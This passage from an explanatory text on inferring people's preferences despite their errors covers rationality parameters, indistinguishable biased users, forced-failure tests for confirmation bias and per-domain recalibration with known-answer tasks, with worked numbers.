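Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low beta when there is no good estimate. Suppose someone slips and chooses an option worth 1 less to them than the alternative. Under their true reward function, this choice has a probability of 27 per cent if beta is 1, but only 0.7 per cent if beta is 5. An observer who assumes a beta of 5 will therefore almost rule out the true reward function after one slip. A low beta exaggerated the inferred preference in the example of the late-starting student, but there the observer had set no limit on the preference's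 size. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the rewards in advance, so a low beta mainly kept the observer from becoming too confident.

Using a separate beta for each type of feedback could not have helped the language models in the other experiment, where all the feedback consisted of comparisons. If three out of four comparisons with known answers are wrong, the best-fitting non-negative beta is zero, and the observer would have to ignore the comparisons.

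Merker and colleagues go further and allow a separate beta for each feature of each question. A beta of zero means the person ignored that feature. Their robot tells people which feature to consider, so it influences their attention as well as modelling it. In simulations where only one feature needed clarifying, this worked well for the first few questions, but performance later declined because the answers no longer showed how people balanced that feature against the others. Some participants in their user study also disliked having to concentrate on one feature.

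### Biased in one world, unbiased in another

Even a perfect judge of individual choices would miss some errors, because those errors affect how a person perceives the results. Biechy and colleagues imagine a user who repeatedly chooses between options whose success rates the user doesn't know. The options could be lists of film recommendations, where a success is a film the user would enjoy. The user keeps an estimate of each list's success rate and of how uncertain that estimate is. Before each choice, the user draws a random guess for each list from the range that seems plausible and picks the list with the highest guess. The observer sees only which list the user picks.

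Now suppose the user has a fixed distortion. A good outcome registers as good with probability u, and a bad outcome registers as good with probability v. If a list's true success rate is μ, the rate the user experiences is:

experienced rate = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

Suppose u is 0.8, v is 0.1, and two lists have true success rates of 0.7 and 0.4. The biased user registers successes from the better list at a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59, and from the worse one at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.38. An unbiased user whose lists truly succeed at rates of 0.59 and 0.38 has the same chance of registering a success after choosing either list. If both users start with the same beliefs, any given sequence of beliefs and choices is as likely for one user as for the other.

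The theorem is that no observer who sees only the choices can tell these users apart better than by guessing, however long they watch. In simulations, computer programs trained to distinguish them were correct about 50 per cent of the time, even after 800 choices. This is an example of the general problem that an observer cannot separate a person's errors from what they want by behaviour alone.

In this example the distortion doesn't change which list seems better to the user. But if u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the experienced rates are 0.45 and 0.60, and the user comes to favour the worse list. An observer who assumed the user was unbiased would conclude that the worse list suits the user best and might recommend more like it.

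The proof depends on the observer not knowing how well the options perform. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the real outcomes could usually tell which user was biased. A task with known success rates would provide the same information, which is another reason to measure errors on tasks where the right answer is known.

### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, which depends on what the user already believes. In their model, the user always registers good outcomes correctly, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. The observer can test for this by making the option fail several times in a row.

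In one simulation, a user initially expects an option to succeed 83 per cent of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed only 23 per cent of the time and will usually switch to one of the two alternatives, whose expected success rates are 33 and 38 per cent. A user who saw all 16 failures as successes expects a success rate of 95 per cent and will almost certainly stay. The observer can therefore learn a lot from the next choice about whether the user is biased.

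The test has two versions. In the coercive version, the observer also makes the user keep choosing the failing option. In the gentler version, the option fails only when the user chooses it freely. The coercive version took 16 rounds to identify the biased user with 95 per cent accuracy, and the gentler version took 27. An unbiased user faced an average of 16.1 failures in the coercive version and 9.6 in the gentler one.

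These figures assume an extremely severe bias, with the user at first recognising only about one failure in 3,600. When the researchers weakened the bias so that the user at first recognised about one in nine, the coercive test needed about 24 rounds, and the gentler version did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds. Nobody has yet tried the test on people, most of whom probably notice far more of their failures than that, so it could be much slower on them, if it worked at all.

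The test can also fail completely when the distortion is fixed. Suppose the user misses some successes but always recognises a failure, so v is 0. A forced failure then affects this user and the unbiased user with the matching experienced rates in the same way, and the observer learns nothing. If v is 0.1, the biased user sees about one forced failure in ten as a success. Starting from the same 83 per cent, this user would expect a success rate of about 30 per cent after 16 failures, compared with 23 per cent for the unbiased user. This difference is much smaller, so it is harder to detect from choices.

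The observer has to know what kind of bias to look for. A user who keeps choosing a failing option may have confirmation bias, but they may also be acting out of habit or correctly believe that the failures are a fluke. Even with a correct diagnosis, the observer can't infer from it how to correct the user's other choices. This approach doesn't require a person's confirmation bias to be the same in every domain, because the observer can repeat the test in each one, but each repetition takes more effort.

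Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use, because users would become frustrated, lose trust or leave. They also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that any tests should be low-stakes, have the user's consent and use evidence the user can verify. Real tests would therefore have to be gentler than the simulated ones, and would probably be less informative.

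### Measuring again in each new domain

A more ordinary option is to measure errors again in each domain, using a few tasks with known goals. The observer would first assume that a new person makes the average error for that domain, then adjust the estimate as the person completes the tasks. Schrum and colleagues planned to do this for driving corrections. Their network would start with the average style of earlier participants, then learn the new person's style from practice drives with known answers.

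A short calculation shows why a few tasks in the right domain could be worth more than many in the wrong one. Suppose people's biases in the new domain have a standard deviation of 1, and each known-goal task has a reliability of 0.25, the average for behavioural measures of risk taking. If the random errors on different tasks are unrelated, the best estimate after n tasks has a mean squared error of:

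error = 1 / (1 + n/3)

The 3 is the ratio of random error to real differences between people at this reliability (0.75 to 0.25). The last column of the table adds a perfectly measured score from another domain. Its correlation of 0.35 is the average correlation between discounting of money and discounting of other outcomes.

| Known-goal tasks in the new domain | Error starting from the domain average | Error with a score from another domain added |
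|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

One noisy task in the new domain improves the estimate more than a perfect measurement from the other domain. After five tasks, the score from the other domain adds almost nothing.

Repeated measurement can be quick. In Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, a computer chose each question about delayed rewards based on the person's earlier answers. It estimated discount rates with a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 in 10 to 20 questions, which took under two minutes. The result held for students, patients with a substance use disorder and online workers. Data from earlier participants can make the process more efficient. *Knowing what to know*, a paper on adaptive testing, describes a perception experiment in which researchers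 used each participant's data to improve the starting estimate for the next, which produced better estimates. It also warns that this may be unfair in settings such as educational testing, where a person's score would depend on who took the test before them.

A discount rate measured in two minutes may still be a preference rather than an error, so the observer also needs tasks in the new domain that have right answers.

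If such tasks are available, the observer can use them to correct the direction of an error as well as reduce its influence. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels from people to correct a large set from a language model. An observer could use the same arithmetic to correct biased human choices with a few tasks that have known answers. Suppose people choose the cautious option in 70 per cent of a large set of decisions. On a small, representative sample with known answers, they choose it 72 per cent of the time, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time. The observer subtracts the 12-point excess from 70 and estimates that the cautious option is right in 58 per cent of the large set.

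With few trusted labels, that correction is itself unreliable, and adding more cheap labels doesn't help much. Frankel and colleagues therefore remove only part of the bias:

share removed = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S/n is the random error from having few of them. If the bias is 12 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the formula removes 90 per cent of the bias. If the bias is 2 points, it removes 20 per cent, because a full correction would probably add more error than it removed. B and S are unknown, so the method estimates them during training.

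The correction works only if the trusted examples are representative of the rest, so an observer would need new trusted examples for each domain. It also corrects a group's average error, so correcting individuals' errors would require enough tasks from each person.

Recalibrating in each domain assumes only that errors are stable between the test tasks and the real decisions in that domain. Even that may fail if the stakes or the format differ, as they did in the experiments on present bias, where people put off more work when their choice was certain to take effect. Ghosal and colleagues describe their calibration as an attempt to "incept" a reward function into a person's head, and admit that this may be difficult outside simple settings. An experimenter can ask a patient to choose the treatment that gives an imaginary person the most pain-free days, and score the answer. But the patient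 may reason quite differently about their own pain, and the experimenter has no right answer against which to score that choice.
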